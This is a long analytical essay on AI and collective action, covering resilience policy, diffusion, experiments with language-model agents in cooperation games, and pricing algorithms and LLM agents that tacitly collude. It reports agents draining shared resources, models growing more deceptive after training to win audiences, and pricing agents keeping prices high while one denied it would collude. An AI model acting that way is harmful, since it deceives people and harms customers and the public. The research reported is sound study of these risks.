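Since nobody can predict AI's harms well, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to limit and recover from harm whatever its source. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully, and hospitals and power grid operators could use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. The main alternative is nonproliferation, or restricting who can obtain powerful AI. They consider it brittle because it fails everywhere at once if someone steals a model or finds a cheap way to train one.

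The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of jobs but not their account of danger. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the two accounts rest on different arguments. A hospital needs years to reorganise itself around AI, but a criminal can use AI to break into that hospital without reorganising anything. Slow diffusion therefore does not protect against misuse. Defence has to come from resilience, and they estimate that restricting access can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most.

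They acknowledge that resilience is difficult because it requires legislators, agencies, companies and local bodies to act together. They think decades of added procedures and veto points have left the American government bad at this. Restricting a few AI companies is tempting partly because a president can do it alone. Resilience is also a public good, since a town that secures its water system protects its neighbours too. The remedy therefore depends on the capacity for collective action that the pessimists expect AI to weaken.

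### Whether adoption is now too fast

Narayanan and Kapoor said from the start that regulators might fail if AI spread into important work before they could intervene. AI's capabilities have since advanced very quickly. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (November 2026) mentions a mathematics professor who worries that his profession has no future, after OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on unsolved problems. But the columnist's bank still lacks a chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer.

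AI adoption looks high or low depending on how it is measured. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, cited in Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*, 37 per cent said that AI contributed to their operating profits. That share is low for a technology that dominates business news, but high if, as Bryan argues, companies must rebuild themselves before AI raises profits. According to Search Engine Journal's *MIT, Anthropic & OpenAI Sent The Same Warning*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI will spread through the economy more slowly and messily than the industry assumes.

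In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor respond to talk of rapid adoption by arguing that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day.

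In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the slowest stage, in which organisations and laws change, had not really begun, even in software engineering. He gave two reasons why better models have not sped it up. First, the accuracy of AI agents rose dramatically over about two years, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A company can hand tasks to an agent that always succeeds on the same 70 per cent of them, but it has to constantly check an agent that might fail at any task 30 per cent of the time. Second, writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, so if AI did that part instantly, a project that used to take three months would still take two. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result, and Narayanan thinks AI is not reducing that work. His conclusion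 would weaken if agents learned to do it as well.

The reply on diffusion is fair, but it makes the claim about time hard to refute, since almost any evidence of rapid uptake can be classed as mere deployment. However, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself without much human help, and the Mint column reports that laboratories already use such techniques on unreleased models. Narayanan answers that many limits lie outside the laboratory. Even a perfect drug designed by AI would still have to go through clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that slow early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

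A slow pace also does not answer the fear of gradual disempowerment, which never depended on speed. Workers who lose their leverage over thirty years instead of three have longer to organise, but they still lose it. Narayanan responds that a world in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy even if the AI were perfectly aligned, and that people should use politics to prevent it. The argument is then about who controls institutions rather than how much time they have.

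### Conflicts that better software cannot settle

Climate change is the usual example for the claim about conflict. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point out that people already know how to limit it by no longer burning fossil fuels, and that renewable energy is now cheaper. They blame the delay on misinformation, economic structures and businesses that profit from it. If an AI system found a better plan, the governments deciding whether to adopt it would still be under pressure from those businesses.

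Alexander's lake suggests a limit to this argument. A filter gives its owner's farm only $1 worth of cleaner water, so cutting the price from $300 to $100 would not change his decision. If the price fell below $1, each owner would buy a filter without needing a pact. Better technology can therefore end a collective action problem by making cooperation cheap enough that each person gains from it on their own. Cheaper solar panels have reduced what a country gives up by cutting its emissions, though coal mine owners still lose money.

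Efficiency can also increase total resource use. If AI halved the energy a factory used for each product, and the factory responded by making three times as many, it would use 50 per cent more energy than before. Economists call this the rebound effect. O'Neill and colleagues would limit it by capping total resource use. A cap needs political agreement because it stops some people from doing things that greater efficiency has made profitable.

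O'Neill and colleagues still think optimisation can do harm. They mainly argue that AI developed in an economy devoted to growth will pursue growth at people's expense. They want AI to "satisfice" instead, meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any single measure to the extreme. A satisficing program at Alanya might look for any schedule that gave every crew a living and left enough fish to breed, and a rotation could pass that test. But the fishers would still have to agree on what counted as a living, so satisficing changes the political question without removing it.

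O'Neill and colleagues recommend governing AI through Ostrom's polycentric governance, in which many bodies at different levels make rules, instead of one central authority or the market. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour several regulators over one. O'Neill and colleagues say little about which bodies would decide what, or how those bodies would restrain companies that can move their computing elsewhere. As a remedy for the race between AI companies, they propose transferring ownership to cooperatives or non-profit bodies. This might weaken the profit motive, but OpenAI joined the race despite beginning as a non-profit.

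### Who chooses the direction, and who can organise

The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that how AI develops is a political choice. Companies can use it to replace workers, or to help nurses and electricians do things they could not do before. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson describe how British workers gained little from the first decades of industrialisation. Wages rose more broadly only later, as workers organised and won political rights, and as new industries created new kinds of work.

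A government can use taxes to influence whether companies automate, without mentioning AI. Suppose a company can pay a clerk $100 for a job or have software do it for $110. Without taxes, it hires the clerk. If the government adds 25 per cent to the cost of wages and 5 per cent to the cost of software, the clerk costs $125 and the software $115.50, so the company automates even though the software is more expensive before tax. A legislature could reverse this result by changing the rates. Acemoglu's argument is weaker where companies face foreign competition, since a country that steers its companies away from automation may lose business to one that does not.

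Someone would also have to persuade the legislature. If conflicts of interest decide the outcome, AI matters politically when it changes which interests can organise, and it appears to be doing so. The few companies with an enormous stake in AI policy are organising, as Olson would have expected. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* reports that Google and Meta have launched a super PAC, a body that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to focus on California. In 2024, opponents of that state's AI safety bill had quickly formed a new coalition, which included AI companies but also scholars who thought the state was overstepping its authority.

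Scattered groups may benefit too, if AI agents make it easier to find members and collect money, but the clearer examples so far are of groups that have struggled. News publishers all want AI companies to pay for their articles. Narayanan and Kapoor consider many existing deals exploitative, because the publishers are weaker and cannot bargain collectively. They suggest that governments could require the companies to negotiate under a regulator's supervision. Such a law would give publishers the bargaining power they have failed to build themselves, but they would first have to win a political fight against companies that are already organised.

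## Whether AI agents cooperate or free-ride

Krier expects residents' agents to cooperate, whereas Critch expects automated companies to compete until they have used up what people need to live. Both predict what software will do when each agent gains by leaving the effort to others. Researchers now test such predictions by having AI agents play the games that economists use to study people. These agents run on large language models, which read a written prompt explaining the rules and what has happened so far, then reply with a move.

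### Three games

Most of the experiments use one of three games. In the public goods game, four people decide how many coins to put in a common pool. In a common-pool resource game, players, like Hardin's herders, draw on a shared stock that renews itself only if they do not take too much.

The collective-risk game adds the threat of a shared loss to the public goods game. In the usual version, six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a known risk that they all lose everything. A player who contributes a fair share of 2 a round keeps 20 if the target is met. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep only 4 when the risk is 90 per cent, so reaching the target is well worthwhile, but 36 when the risk is 10 per cent, so it is not. Free-riding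 is also less tempting than in the public goods game. At 90 per cent risk, if the other five have contributed exactly their shares, a player who contributes nothing can expect to keep 4 instead of 20.

### From GovSim to CoopEval

GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, had groups of language-model agents manage a fishery and other shared resources. Most groups exhausted the resource. Even the best model sustained it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs.

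A year later, Guzman Piedrahita and another group of colleagues published *Corrupted by Reasoning*, in which agents played a repeated public goods game and could pay to reward or punish one another. Some ordinary models kept contributions high, but models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, were much worse at sustaining them. This suggested that better reasoning might make agents more selfish.

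Later results suggest that explanation is incomplete. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning before answering, and told each agent to maximise its own points. In games that two or three agents played only once, the newer models nearly always made the selfish move, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, and it contributed only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. People usually contribute more than that when they play once.

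### Agents that pay whatever the risk

The collective-risk game produced almost the opposite behaviour. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six copies of the same model played together, ten times at each of 11 risk levels. All the models except Grok contributed about as much at 10 per cent risk as at 90 per cent, and all except GPT contributed even when there was no risk. People responded much more to the risk. When researchers first ran this game with human players, half the groups met the target at 90 per cent risk, and none did at 10 per cent.

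Willingness to pay did not guarantee a good result. Gemini's groups always reached the target, and their members paid almost equal shares. Grok's groups also always reached it, but they overpaid so heavily that each player kept an average of 5 units, compared with 20 for a Gemini player. Qwen's groups reached it in 2 per cent of games. Their members typically paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, then nearly all paid nothing in the last.

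One such player can make a group fail if the others contribute only just enough. Five Gemini players and one Qwen player succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. A group of Grok players could still succeed with a Qwen player because they contributed far more than they needed to.

### A reserve that runs dry

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared store of electricity for 24 rounds. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Each agent had spare power by day and a shortage at night. The researchers prompted each agent to keep its own supply going and warned it that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone. The agents could not talk to each other or see what the others had taken.

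Together the four agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve, which refilled fastest when it was half full. When it could regain at least 11 a round, all three models kept it at or very near half full. When it could regain only about 9, the agents nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, and most of the resulting shortages came in the second half of the game. They could have avoided this by switching off some appliances or requesting less.

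Self-interest alone does not explain the failure. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish players would have preserved the reserve if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before, but would have drained it at 90 per cent. This percentage is the weight *w* from the repeated public goods game, and the agents behaved as if theirs were too low to preserve the reserve. The experiment does not show whether they were impatient, planned badly or misunderstood how the reserve refilled. Letting the models reason for longer greatly reduced the shortfall for Gemini but did not help GPT or Grok.

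### Larger groups

These experiments involve a handful of agents, whereas Krier has thousands in mind. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied bigger groups using little compute. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies in plain words, some for the good of the group and some for a selfish player, and then to turn each strategy into a short program. The programs played 20-round versions of all three games in groups of up to 256.

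Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude, and tended to copy users with higher earnings. They scored the results from 0 for the worst possible total to 100 for the best. With groups of 4, the scores settled at 65 in the public goods game, 57 in the collective-risk game and 91 in the shared-resource game. With groups of 64, the scores were 4, 23 and 15 respectively, and at least four-fifths of users had chosen a selfish strategy.

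In small groups, chance sometimes puts cooperative players together, and they earn so much that others copy them. If 40 per cent of users are cooperative, about one in 40 groups of four will have no selfish member, but a group of 64 will almost always have at least one. The incentive to contribute also shrank as groups grew. In the public goods game, each coin a player contributed returned half a coin to her in a group of 4, but only about 3 per cent of a coin in a group of 64. The result therefore fits Olson's argument that large groups struggle because each member's share of the benefit shrinks, but it does not show that AI agents handle large groups worse than people would.

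### When remembering makes things worse

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents often cooperate less when they can see more of a game's history. In theory, memory should help players cooperate, because they can only punish cheating that they remember. In the study, two or three copies of a model played one of four games for up to 500 rounds, and the number of past rounds they could see varied from none to 80. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of seven openly available models and four games. In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B contributed 75 per cent of the time when it could see two rounds and 4 per cent when it could see 80, but Llama-3.3-70B contributed every time when it could see 80.

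The damage came mainly from the history's content, not its length. When Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented cooperation, the agents cooperated much more. A long record lets agents see old offences, so one selfish move can lead to many rounds of retaliation. Members of the lasting communities Ostrom studied, who often gave first offenders only a small fine, avoided such prolonged retaliation.

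Written reasoning often made the problem worse. In one game with 80 rounds in view, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it answered immediately, but only 7 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. Liu and colleagues retrained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, and its contributions in the public goods game with 80 rounds in view rose from 50 to nearly 100 per cent. But 98 per cent of the examples ended in a cooperative move, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of the reasoning.

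### The model, the prompt or the rules

The prompts partly explain why agents free-rode in *CoopEval* but paid in the collective-risk game even at zero risk. Tewolde and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own points. In their basic prompt, Huynh and colleagues stated no personal goal, called the pool a "climate account" and said the group "must" reach the target. Neutral wording alone changed little, but when they added that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude's average payment at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3, and Gemini's from about 20 to 1.4.

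Even with the instruction, Claude and Gemini still paid about 20 at 10 per cent risk, although a group that paid nothing could expect to keep much more. Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly responded to the size of the risk, paying about 8 at 10 per cent and 20 at 90 per cent. In tests with the basic prompt, three of the models usually identified the more profitable strategy when asked separately, but they did not follow it. A habit of dividing the required total equally would explain this better than either selfishness or concern for the group.

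The choice of model matters too, since Llama and GPT-OSS behaved very differently in the same public goods game. The language of the prompt can matter as well. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran games in English and Vietnamese and found that the language sometimes made as much difference as the model. They also saw agents become more selfish towards the end of a game. However, in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found no such change in the final round among Qwen 2.5 models. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, whereas people's contributions fall.

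The rules had the most consistent effect. All three models in the energy experiment preserved the reserve when it refilled quickly and drained it when it refilled slowly, though the prompt stayed the same. Asking which rules make agents cooperate may therefore be more useful than looking for a naturally cooperative model.

### Rules that restored cooperation

*CoopEval* compares several such rules. Its scores run from 0, the payoff when everyone is selfish, to 100, the payoff when everyone cooperates.

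| Rule | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agents play once | 7 |
| Repetition | The same agents play again, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time | 59 |
| Reputation, short record | Partners change every round and can see each other's recent moves | 32 |
| Reputation, long record | Partners can also see how each other's earlier partners had behaved | 23 |
| Mediation | Agents can let a mediator with a published plan choose their moves | 70 |
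| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on their moves | 80 |

Contracts change what each move is worth. In one of the games, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both are selfish. If only one is selfish, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose they agree that a selfish player must give the other 2 points. Being selfish towards a cooperative partner now earns 1 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating is also better against a selfish partner, because the transfer raises its payoff from 0 to 2. The agents proposed the contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

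Mediation resembles Tennenholtz's programs, which contribute only if everyone else uses the same program. Here too, the agents wrote the mediators' plans and voted on them. Reputation helped less than expected, although earlier research suggests that people respond well to it. The longer record helped less than the short one, which fits the finding that agents handle long histories badly.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what happens when people switch to the models that earn most. Without any of these rules, the average score fell to 2. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to 99 or 100. Whether competition between agents destroyed or spread cooperation therefore depended on the rules. Alexander's rats had no way to make or enforce an agreement, so their situation matches the simulation without these rules.

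These scores come from groups of two or three, and the experimenters enforced every contract automatically at no cost. A larger group would have to solve the problem Dixit and Olson identified, in which people gain by staying out of the agreement. Outside the laboratory, someone also has to enforce the contracts against selfish players.

*CoopEval* did not test conversation or fines. In GovSim, communication was critical to sustaining a resource, as it was for people in Ostrom's laboratory experiments. The evidence on sanctions is more mixed. The agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* could punish each other much as Fehr and Gächter's players could, but only some models used this power to sustain cooperation.

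### Training models to win an audience

Companies may also train their agents to beat rivals. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), named after the force in Alexander's essay, studied how such training affects honesty. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the two small models on the winning messages. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

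The trained models beat their untrained versions, but usually by only a few percentage points. The largest gains over an even split were about 6 points in sales, 5 in elections and 7.5 on social media. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for deception and other harms. Both became more common after training in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Qwen's social media posts changed most, with the share containing disinformation rising from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. The share in Llama's posts fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent.

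Some of the headline increases are small in absolute terms. El and Zou report a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing for Llama, but the share of its pitches that misrepresented a product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, or about three more pitches in a thousand. In two of the three runs of this check, the trained and untrained models had exactly the same rate. The social media result for Qwen is much stronger, since it varied little between runs.

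The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described its members by age, income and similar traits instead of by biography, training still produced more populism and more misleading sales pitches. But on average, disinformation in campaign messages did not increase, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent, which supports the gains in persuasion. But they only said which description would make them more likely to buy. Real customers can return a product that does not match its description and warn others about it, so lying may be less profitable in a real market than in the simulation.

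Each model also learned from contests between its own messages, not from rivals that adapted to it. The experiment therefore supports one step in Alexander's argument, that rewarding whatever wins approval can reduce honesty, but it does not show companies driving one another to lie more over time. OpenAI blocked El and Zou's attempt to train a model on campaign messages through its service, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

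### People who delegate

People often choose an agent and let it make the moves. In 2022, Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues had people play the collective-risk game, and groups did better when their members delegated their moves to programs. This is probably because people who commit to a program in advance cannot later hold back contributions out of temptation or annoyance with the others. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people with programs. Participants also wrongly expected the programs to contribute less.

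People might choose differently if they could see which programs earned most. Within any group in this game, whoever contributes least ends up with most, so people who copied the highest earner in their own group would gradually choose programs that contribute less. The simulated users in the study by Willis and colleagues shifted towards such programs when groups were large.

Generous agents can also encourage others to pay less. In the collective-risk study by Huynh and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna paid about 20 units when it played with copies of itself but only 10.5 when it played with five generous Grok players. If people respond in the same way, a company that makes its agents more generous may shift costs onto its own customers without raising total contributions much.

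### From games to deployed agents

A game lets researchers change one rule while holding everything else constant, which is almost impossible in a market. Games are therefore a good way to compare rules and to find failures before a company releases an agent. For instance, a company that tested its agent only with copies of that agent would not know that one different agent could make the whole group fail.

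Results may also carry over from one game to another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used models' play in each of the three games to estimate what the models seemed to value. The estimates from each game helped predict play in the other two, but standard tests of economic preferences, which ask about things like fairness and concern for others, did not do so consistently. A company that wants to know how its agent will treat a shared resource is therefore likely to learn more by watching it use one than by asking about its values.

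The percentages from these games are poor forecasts of how often deployed agents will free-ride. An agent in a game usually knows the rules and payoffs and has the same powers as its partners. An agent that buys parts for a factory, however, may not know who else depends on the same supplier, and its employer can rewrite its instructions after poor results. Many of the experiments also used small or inexpensive models, and behaviour differed so much between models that the results may not hold for the next version.

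Automated systems already overuse shared resources outside the laboratory. Willis and colleagues point to programs that collect training data for AI companies. These programs sent so many requests to some small code-hosting websites that the sites went down. Collecting more data benefited each program's operator, while the outages harmed the sites' owners and users. Unlike the agents sharing the energy reserve, a website's owner can block the programs or charge them for access.

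## Whether pricing algorithms coordinate at the public's expense

Cooperation in games about shared resources makes everyone better off, but cooperation between sellers usually means higher prices for their customers. Two shops that both keep their prices high earn more than two shops that compete, but either could win customers by undercutting the other. Sellers therefore face a collective action problem, and buyers benefit when sellers fail to solve it. Markets also offer the best field evidence on how optimising systems interact, because companies have used pricing software for years.

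### How high prices can last without an agreement

Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a round when both charge high prices. A seller that undercuts the other earns 18 in that round, but starts a price war that leaves each of them with 4 in every later round. Undercutting therefore gains 8 once and costs 6 a round from then on. By the condition for repeated games, high prices can hold if the weight each seller gives to the next round is at least

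8 ÷ (8 + 6) = 8/14, or about 0.57.

Software can make this condition easier to meet. It detects price cuts faster, which lowers the threshold, as in the public-goods game. It also shortens the rounds. If prices change monthly, a seller who values next month's profit half as much as this month's has a weight of 0.5, which is too low to sustain high prices. If prices change weekly, the same seller's weight from one week to the next is about 0.84. Her patience hasn't changed, but undercutting now gains her only a week of extra sales. Shopping agents that compare every price could have the opposite effect, by bringing an undercutter more customers.

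Tacit collusion occurs when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. Competition law mostly targets agreements to fix prices rather than high prices themselves, so managers who only watch each other's prices and decide not to undercut them usually do not break the law. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) points out that in most jurisdictions a company can therefore legally adopt pricing software on its own, even if the software learns to collude tacitly.

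### Programs that learned to punish undercutting

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would learn tacit collusion by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, a method that improves a table of estimates by trial and error. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered the last price each of the two sellers had charged, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. Its table had a cell for every price in every situation, or 3,375 cells in all. Each cell held an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each round the program updated the cell it had just used:

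new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

Here *α* determines how far one round can shift the estimate, and 0.95 is the weight on the next round. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

The formula contains no instruction to collude, but its last term makes the program's estimates depend on how its rival responds. A price cut brings in more profit immediately. If the rival tends to respond by cutting its own price, the next situation is worth less, and over many rounds the program's estimate of the value of undercutting falls.

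Calvano and colleagues measured how much the sellers gained with the formula

*Δ* = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

*Δ* is 0 if the sellers earn no more than they would under competition, and 1 if they earn as much as a single owner of all the firms could. With two sellers, *Δ* averaged between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on how the programs learned. In one typical set-up it was 0.85, and it fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. In early experiments with human sellers, pairs often colluded tacitly, but groups of four or more almost never did.

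To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and then both gradually returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven rounds. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price to about 1.54, which was still above the competitive price of about 1.47. This short price war made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. When the programs could not remember past prices, or gave little weight to future profit, most of the extra profit disappeared. With a weight of 0.35 on future profit, *Δ* was only 0.16. This is good evidence that retaliation sustained the high prices, because a program needs memory to retaliate, and retaliation deters only a program that values future profit.

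However, the programs learned slowly. With average settings they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, or about 19 months at one a minute. They started raising prices much earlier, but a real company would still lose money while its program experimented.

### Language models that avoid price wars

Language models need no such training, because they can set prices from written instructions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent was instructed to maximise its firm's long-run profit. It saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and wrote plans for its next turn. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them that their competitor was also software.

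The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two prompts. The first told the agents not to undermine profitability. The second encouraged them to try risky or aggressive prices and reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were much higher with the first, which brought total profits close to those of a monopoly. When asked, agents given the first prompt also confirmed that lower prices sell more, so the prompts seem to have changed what the agents focused on rather than the information they had.

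To learn why, the researchers returned to early rounds of the finished games and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set its price higher than it originally had by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount. The written plans therefore influence prices, but this effect probably explains only part of the result. Just 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans mentioned price wars, and the agents retaliated mildly. When a rival cut its price by a dollar, agents with the first prompt lowered their next price by about 10 cents on average, and agents with the second by about 2 cents.

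Fish and colleagues report that their main findings also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same difference between prompts but a weaker overall effect. Average prices ended above the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs with the first prompt and 29 per cent with the second. A shopkeeper may not know that the prompt's wording matters. She could ask her software whether it would collude, but when Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, it answered that it would not.

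### Sellers with different software

In most of these markets, every seller used the same program. Real competitors may buy software from different companies or give it different goals or data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such differences matter, mainly with agents based on DeepSeek-R1. Patient agents were told to maximise profit over a long period, and short-sighted agents over a short one.

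| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data on rivals' past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
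| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, as the theory predicts. In the worked example, a seller whose weight on the next round is below 0.57 will undercut its rival, however patient that rival is. A seller that cannot see its rival's prices has trouble knowing when to retaliate. Differences in model size were an exception, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

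*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) found that mixing models gives buyers less protection than this suggests. Each market had four sellers, which used inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Lee ran 20 markets of 200 rounds for each of 11 combinations. When all four sellers used the same model, *Δ* averaged 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's figure was low because its prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, not because it competed.

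Markets with a mixture of models averaged 0.31 and markets with a single model averaged 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 0.92, while those with one seller of each of the four kinds reached 0.02. After a correction for the number of mixtures tested, no mixture differed reliably from the average of its models' single-model markets. Lee's results therefore do not identify which mixtures are dangerous, but they show that a regulator cannot rely on a diversity of models alone to keep prices down.

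These high prices depended less on punishment than those of the Q-learning programs. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices fell during the first 30 rounds and then mostly held steady. After that, Gemini cut its own price in response to only 22 per cent of new undercuts, and Claude did so for 18 per cent. A more aggressive competitor might therefore have taken many of their customers. In mixed markets DeepSeek earned the most, partly by charging slightly less than Gemini, which had kept prices high. A law that penalised only the seller that led prices upward would therefore not cover DeepSeek, the highest earner.

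The results also depend on how a company connects the model to the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that read the full price history and chose a price every round kept prices high. When agents that read a summary and updated their strategy only every 25 rounds competed with each other, prices fell towards the competitive level. When agents with different set-ups competed, one sometimes posted a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, and both prices stayed above cost. Inspecting the model and the prompt is therefore not enough to predict what a pricing agent will do.

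### German petrol stations

Germany makes petrol stations report their price changes, so economists can follow individual stations through the day. AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but stations did not announce whether they had bought it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) inferred adoption from sudden changes in four measures of a station's pricing: how many times a day it changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

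Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits. An ambitious manager might buy software and cut costs in the same month. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted whether each station would adopt from the share of its brand's stations that had, reasoning that headquarters often help stations pay for new technology whatever the local conditions. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins, the difference between price and cost, by about 15 per cent.

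Stations without a local competitor gained nothing from the software, which suggests that it did not raise margins simply by setting prices more skilfully. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, put that increase at almost 40 per cent compared with markets where no station adopted the software. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase, which is how sellers would behave if they were discouraging undercutting.

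The prices drivers paid would have risen much less than margins. If petrol costs €1.50 a litre and the station's margin is 10 cents, a 40 per cent increase in the margin adds 4 cents, or less than 3 per cent of the price. The study also cannot show whether neighbouring stations used the same software, which matters because one supplier could coordinate its customers' prices. If a brand changed its pricing policy when it introduced the software, some of the effect could come from the new policy. Even so, the study is better evidence than any simulation that pricing software can weaken competition, because margins rose only where the theory predicts.

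### RealPage and the rents of competing landlords

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and its customers often compete for the same tenants. In 2022, ProPublica reported legal experts' concerns that this could lead to cartel-like behaviour. The Justice Department later sued, as did renters, who alleged that landlords shared confidential data on rents and occupancy through the software and then used its recommendations to charge more. If so, a shared supplier could coordinate landlords without programs that learned to collude by themselves, so the case is evidence about pooled data more than about independent algorithms.

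RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2025). A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists the main terms. The software may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may still train its models on such data once they are at least 12 months old, but the models may not estimate location effects for areas smaller than a state. The company must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned the rents of competing users. A court-appointed monitor will check that it complies.

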